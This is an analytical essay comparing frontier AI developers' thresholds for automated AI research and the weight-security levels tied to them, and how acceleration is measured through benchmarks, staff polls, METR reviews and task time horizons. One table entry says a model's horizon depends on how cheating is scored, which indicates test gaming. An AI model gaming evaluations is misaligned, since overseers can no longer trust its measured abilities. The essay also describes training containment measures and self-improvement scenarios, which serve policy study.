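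The two readings differ greatly. Suppose compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress while compute grows as before, algorithms improve ninefold and effective compute grows only 27-fold, one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold without faster compute growth, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year, three times their usual pace. Even this understates the difference, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. A company could therefore double its researchers' output and remain well below the threshold.

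The next two versions left the research threshold alone, but Anthropic revised it again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it can be met in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- Progress in overall AI capabilities doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. It must be twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

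In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would be without them, but something else slowed it down and kept the overall pace constant. The threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the existing trend might just continue. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

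Anthropic's decision not to compare the pace of progress with and without the model makes sense for a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a weaker trigger for weight security. If a shortage of new chips halved the pace of AI progress and automated researchers doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged, and the developer would not have crossed the threshold by this route. Yet a rival state with the same shortage and no automated researchers could double its own pace by stealing the weights, because the value of the theft depends on how much faster the thief could work with the model than without it.

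### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Version 3.0 also changed what happens once a model crosses the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it or an equally strong interim measure, the company would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

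Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has had separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. State-grade security appears only in the industry column. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer past the research threshold make a strong argument that stealing the weights will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

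The result the policy recommends seems to require more security than the level it recommends. A model that could double the pace of AI progress would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic allows the requirement to vary with the attackers. Developers would defend against the strongest plausible thieves outside a credible safety regime, while states or companies inside one would not have to treat one another as threats. An agreement between the leading AI powers could therefore lower the level of security that the policy recommends.

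In the column for its own plans, Anthropic lists ambitious research projects on unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, thorough logging of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and published risk reports with some outside review. By April 2026, it had launched the security projects without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and had replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed targets. But it describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments, and none of them commits Anthropic to reaching SL4 by any date or in response to any capability.

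Anthropic still has some binding promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong safety case. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying development if necessary. Neither promise covers a very plausible situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to.

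All of these are promises in a voluntary policy, which the company can amend with its board's approval. California's SB 53 could give such promises legal force, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as part of how it complies with such laws, so a promise in the policy does not necessarily become a legal duty.

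### The argument from collective action

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. In its view, if a careful company pauses to build better protection while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one falls behind the frontier and can no longer do useful safety research there. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

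Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by governments and rivals. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company acting alone might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and Anthropic cited RAND's doubts about SL5 to support this. Anthropic said it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

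The argument had already appeared in a footnote to version 2.2, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 based the policy's structure on that exception.

The collective-action argument has some force for theft in particular. If three companies have similar models and only one reaches SL4, a foreign intelligence service can steal from one of the other two and get much the same capability, despite what the first company spent on protection.

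Critics of the change can reasonably answer that security protects the developer's own most valuable asset, so a company gains from it even when its rivals do nothing, whereas a pause mainly helps other people. A company could promise to reach SL4 by a certain capability level and accept some loss of speed without promising to stop training. The theft of a model also matters more when that model is ahead of the rest, as every leading developer hopes its own will be.

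The old promises also had some influence on rivals. Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. A promise that a company drops as soon as a rival refuses to follow puts less pressure on that rival, and if every company makes its security depend on the others, none has to act first. Anthropic can reply that a promise nobody could keep would have been broken or quietly weakened when it mattered. That reply is convincing for SL5, which one company probably could not build alone, but less so for SL4, which RAND described as demanding but did not call impossible.

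OpenAI has also come to doubt that voluntary policies will be enough. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's could eventually need to become widely mandated safety standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also called for international standards, partly to solve collective-action problems. A legal requirement would remove much of Anthropic's reason for separating its plans from its recommendations, at least among the companies the law could reach.

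### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has two capability levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends security in line with RAND's SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation.

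Google DeepMind's policy refers directly to RAND's scale, which makes it easier to compare with other policies, but the company uses each level to refer to the principles behind it, not the specific measures RAND lists. Google DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field, and has said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It therefore held a position close to Anthropic's current one before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

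OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls the same capability AI self-improvement and sets two levels for it, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher, as they worked in 2024, a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its security controls must then meet OpenAI's own High standard, which the framework describes in general terms without a RAND level.

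OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical when it can improve itself recursively, meaning that AI research is fully automated. The sign of this is either an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI had not defined the safeguards for this level, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

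This text may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the framework. Two weeks later, it still used the existing framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

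On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the company trains its models in environments without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures are mainly meant to contain the model. Isolation may also make theft harder, but the measures do not specify which thieves the weights should be safe from, or how capable a model must be before stricter protection begins.

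Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it had no threshold for research automation. A Meta model could have automated all of the company's AI research without crossing any threshold, as long as it lacked the listed capabilities in those areas.

### Similar capabilities, different security levels

The table compares the thresholds. It includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy because that was the last version to attach binding security requirements to these thresholds.

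| Company and text | Threshold | Security called for | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fully automate an entry-level, remote-only researcher | ASL-3, mainly against non-state attackers | Yes, until February 2026 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | At least ASL-4, against states; never specified | Yes, until February 2026 |
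| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or double AI progress through automation | Roughly SL4 | No; recommended to the industry |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 | No; recommended level |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Fully automate any Google team working on AI | SL4 | No; recommended level |
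| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Like a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's High standard; no RAND level | Yes, but OpenAI may relax it if a rival does less |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Research agent better than any human, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | None specified; development halts until it is | Yes, with the same exception |
| Meta (February 2025) | None | None | Not applicable |

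The companies agree most closely about full research automation, for which both Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend about SL4. But to meet Anthropic's threshold, models would have to replace its entire research staff, whereas Google DeepMind's wording could mean every research team or just one.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree more about acceleration. Under Anthropic's recommendation, a model that doubled the pace of AI progress would need roughly SL4 security. Google DeepMind would presumably regard a doubling as substantial, in which case the same model would need SL3 until it could also automate a whole team. Anthropic would then be defending its weights against leading states, while Google DeepMind would be defending equally valuable weights against criminal syndicates and insiders.

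Anthropic's threshold falls between OpenAI's two levels. Giving every researcher a good engineering assistant would probably not double overall progress, so a model could reach High well before it met Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's higher level can require a new generation in a fifth of the usual time, which is much faster than Anthropic's doubling. A model that tripled the speed of AI progress would pass Anthropic's threshold but could remain at High under OpenAI's policy, unless it was also better at research than any human scientist.

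None of the policies calls for SL5. They identify the kind of model most likely to attract a state's top-priority operations, then recommend SL4, an unnamed security level or a halt. SL4 may be the most that a company can realistically promise. If so, the SL4 recommendation reflects what developers can build, though the model's value would justify stronger security.

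## How developers judge whether the research threshold has been crossed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a revised prospectus that it had met the research automation threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this prospectus with an earlier version, which had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new version, Anthropic based its finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document published with the model) that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

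As Zinner observed, both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's July policy allows for this because it counts a doubling of progress that the company expects as well as one that has happened. Developers cannot measure the pace of AI research directly, so they infer it from test results, records of who does the work, staff estimates and the trend in benchmark scores. The resulting figures range from less than twice the old pace to more than 50 times.

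### Tests on set tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

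Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative. An outsider with the code could also repeat the test. But people have already chosen the goal and how to score it, and making those choices is a large part of research.

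Anthropic has also tested Claude on open-ended problems. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

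Deciding what to try next is closer to the judgement that human researchers still supply. To test it, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour in a session with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

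Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of moments favours the models. In 127 other cases where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. At those two win rates, a model would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher made poor moves more than two thirds of the time.

### How much of the work AI does

Records of daily work are less artificial than tests. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

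In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 types of task, from designing experiments to fixing broken training runs, and each month rated how much of the work Claude did. The scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

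Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026. Its share was 1 per cent in March, 3 per cent in April, 12 per cent in May, 14 per cent in June, 22 per cent in July and 26 per cent in August. No type of task reached level 5.

Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own contribution, then compared a sample of the ratings with staff ratings. Staff chose the same level as Claude 59 per cent of the time and came within one level 97 per cent of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. Claude therefore seems no less consistent than the staff, but the levels are imprecise, so the rise since February means more than the exact figure of 26 per cent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

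The share of tasks done by AI also doesn't reflect how much each task matters. In Epoch AI's own map of work at frontier laboratories, AI leads on writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code. People still choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what to release, and AI does little more than help them think. A company could therefore automate most of its tasks and still be limited by how quickly people make those decisions.

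OpenAI describes its progress by comparing its system to a kind of employee. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used this term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is based on the length of the tasks the system can do, not on how much it speeds up OpenAI's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028.

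### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic also asks its staff how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated about 12 times as much on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

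Those October figures come from informal Slack polls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was studying Anthropic at the time and considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons, which are that staff put little effort into their answers and that a speedup for individual employees does not mean an equal speedup for the company. Anthropic itself had expected the true figure for March to be somewhat below four, citing METR research in which software developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

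METR (2026) had raised similar objections to the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In the full review, METR noted that the risk report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including the survey, internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

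On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold then in force, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic removed the threshold from its policy.

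### Looking for a bend in the trend

The remaining threshold concerns overall progress, which no single task or survey can measure. Anthropic tracks it with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic compares how fast its models' scores rose before and after a chosen date. If the later slope is twice the earlier one, the rate of progress has doubled.

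METR ran this test with Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to that data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Globaia reports that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

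Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave at least 1.5, and that its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The higher figure is the relevant one for weight security, because a thief inside the company's network would look for the best model there, released or not.

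The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the data neither establish a doubling nor rule one out. The result therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove its models were below the threshold could not do so with these data, while one that had to act only on proof of a doubling would not need to change anything. Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

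The ratio also depends on which models the analyst includes, and it fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other companies. METR thought this figure would be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, because some of its apparent acceleration would then be catching up. The figure would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Infobae reports that the ratio is also in doubt because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

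Anthropic's threshold requires automated research to be plausibly responsible for a large part of the doubling in pace, and a bend in the trend does not show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it in October 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone would in that case be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. This matches multiplying the contributions together, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

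To apply its threshold, Anthropic must also judge whether the acceleration seems likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's data are consistent with both a single jump to a higher speed and a loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next. If the pace stays doubled, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, while the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth if there is a loop. Three writers at the publication Scheme estimate that the real speed-up is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 if one larger training run caused the jump, although METR's finding about compute counts against that explanation.

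Waiting for more data would make a faster trend easier to confirm. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a model would score less than 4 points above the old trend after three months. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates its index, so a difference that small is weak evidence. After a year, the difference would be 15 points and much harder to dismiss, but the company would have spent that year training and storing models under its old security.

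### Why faster research need not mean equally faster progress

Anthropic's figures for 2026 include a 52-fold speed-up on its coding test, eight times as much code, a 12-fold increase estimated by its staff, and a doubling of overall progress. These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different parts of the process, and the slow parts limit overall progress.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so the researcher finishes it 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, since its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

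Code output is a doubtful measure for the same reason. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has modelled the case in which code is useful only in step with the rest of a researcher's work. If coding took half the researcher's time at first, the amount of code could at most double. Since it rose eightfold, much of the new code probably serves projects that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and repairs that engineers had put off for years. This work has some value, but less per line than the code engineers used to write.

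Compute for experiments is another constraint. As an illustration, suppose progress depends equally on research labour, *L*, and computing power, *C*:

Progress = √(*L* × *C*)

If AI doubles effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Doubling progress would take four times the labour, or twice the labour and twice the computing power. With computing power unchanged, the fourfold increase in labour estimated in the March poll would double progress, and the 12-fold increase estimated in October would raise it about 3.5-fold, which is above METR's range. Either the staff overestimated or labour matters less than the formula assumes. A 12-fold increase in labour would only double progress if labour's exponent were about 0.28 instead of 0.5.

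Nobody has established the right exponent. It probably differs between companies, and it may differ even more between a developer and a thief. Anthropic already employs many leading researchers, so automated ones add to a large base. A state with many chips but few such researchers might increase its effective labour by a much larger factor if it stole the same weights. A developer that measures only its own acceleration could underestimate how much its model would help that state.

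### When the developer is the judge

A research threshold tracks what a state would want to steal more closely than a compute count does, but the company that decides whether its models have crossed the threshold is also the one that would pay for better security.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". After reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had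 already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its own determination five days after METR published its review, and nearly four months after 15 July.

Anthropic had kept training models in the meantime. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. If Anthropic had waited for the formal determination before strengthening its security, all three would have finished training under the weaker security.

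Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that a company will always place itself just below the line. But under its July policy, meeting the threshold does not require it to reach SL4, so the announcement committed it to little new spending on security. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose important facts, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. A company facing a binding and expensive requirement might conclude from the same data that it had not met the threshold.

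Outsiders can't easily check the judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. This difficulty is particular to the research trigger, because evidence that a model accelerates research often also shows how to accelerate it, and publishing that evidence could help the states that the security is supposed to keep out.

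Outside reviewers with confidential access can partly check a developer's judgment. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It reached its own conclusions about Anthropic, which went further than the company's public report. But Anthropic invited METR to do the review, which lasted only 11 weeks. According to Globaia, METR was also due to examine how much of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety work, but Anthropic cancelled this before METR reached a conclusion.

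Permanent reviewers could shorten the delay by noticing a change as it happens instead of reconstructing it months later. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as the R&D Automation Index. For a weight-security trigger, they would also need the authority to declare the threshold crossed, or at least to tell a regulator that they disagreed with the company. Without either power, they would be better-informed critics of a decision the developer still made.

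Another remedy is to use earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, which Anthropic has called potentially sensible but has not adopted. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect real automation and propose other measures of it. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to staff. An auditor could calculate this from a company's accounts without learning its methods, though the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

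An easier measure still has to give enough warning. Claude led 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work in March 2026, and the company declared the main threshold met eight months later. Even a trigger set at 1 per cent would have left less time than the one to two years Thiergart thought the SL5 work needed. Code share began to rise in 2025 and would have given a longer warning. But a trigger set at, say, a tenth of merged code would catch any software company that uses AI heavily, including those that have never trained a model.

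## Task length as a trigger

If a measure rose at a steady rate, a developer could forecast when its models would cross a threshold, instead of finding out months later that they already had. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. METR introduced it in March 2025 and has since applied it to many leading models.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Long tasks matter because they require a model to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A state could use those skills in many kinds of work,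 which makes the time horizon a plausible proxy for broad value.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks and finds out how long each one takes a person. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were single steps that took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In one 56-minute task, the programmer writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest took about 30 hours. Software scores every task, so each needs a result that software can check.

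METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

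According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, the model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person a time *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *P* is one half. *P* plotted against the logarithm of *t* is the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is 0.8.

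On the original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Those two values give:

*b* = ln 4 / ln (289/27) ≈ 0.58

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. On this curve, the model would still complete 33 per cent of 16-hour tasks, but its 90 per cent horizon would be only about 7 minutes.

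The gap between the two horizons also depends on the choice of curve. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) warned that results on very easy tasks strongly affect the slope. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 54 minutes, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 11 to a factor of 3.5. A legal threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the success rate and the method of fitting the curve.

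### From half a minute to a working week

The table gives METR's 50 per cent horizons for some leading models. The earlier figures and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
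| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
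| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Longer and more open-ended tasks |

The values don't all come from the same set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting.

The figure for Astra comes from the latest update, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that the horizon of frontier models now doubles about every 3.6 months.

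Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2024, METR calculated 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with the enlarged set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the plot before the November update.

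The choice of rate makes little difference over a few months but a great deal over several years. The next table starts from a task length of 40 hours in September 2026 and shows when, at each rate, a model would succeed half the time at tasks that amount to a month's work (167 hours) or a year's (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
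| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Even at the slowest rate, the horizon reaches one month in 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031. A security plan based on that forecast would now be at least a year late, although the paper had noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

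### Who has used task length as a tripwire

Anthropic came closest to making task length a trigger for weight security. It first used software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as an early test of autonomy, and in October 2024 they became a checkpoint in its old policy. The checkpoint prompted preparations only for ASL-3, so it had no connection with state-grade security.

The checkpoint also did not clearly define when a model had reached it. On METR's scale, a model passed two hours at 50 per cent success in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours in February 2026, though the interval around that estimate extends down to five. At 80 per cent success, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours, the middle of Anthropic's range, in early 2026. Depending on how it is read, the checkpoint could therefore have taken effect in the summer of 2025 or well into 2026.

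No current policy of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta ties a security level for weights to a time horizon, nor do the laws that use training compute. OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" includes a task length, but as part of a development goal, not a security threshold.

METR uses horizons as one piece of evidence when it judges risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or spreading out of control. The conclusion rested partly on the model being a small step beyond GPT-5, with no critical changes in how OpenAI had built or trained it. A fixed limit in hours would not have accounted for this comparison.

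Forecasters put the important task lengths much higher. The AI Futures Project uses a scale like METR's to forecast when AI systems could take over the programming at an AI company. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the project's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, included a fast-takeoff scenario in which, by late 2026, models would complete tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take people more than a year.

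A task-length trigger for state-grade security would probably fall between a few days and a year. With models below that range, people still have to divide a project into pieces, decide what each should achieve and combine the results. A model that could reliably do months of work alone would do much of this too, and a state with enough chips could run thousands of copies.

### Too few long tasks

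METR's original and enlarged task sets could not measure horizons of that length. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR has said that none takes more than 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data put almost no upper limit on its horizon.

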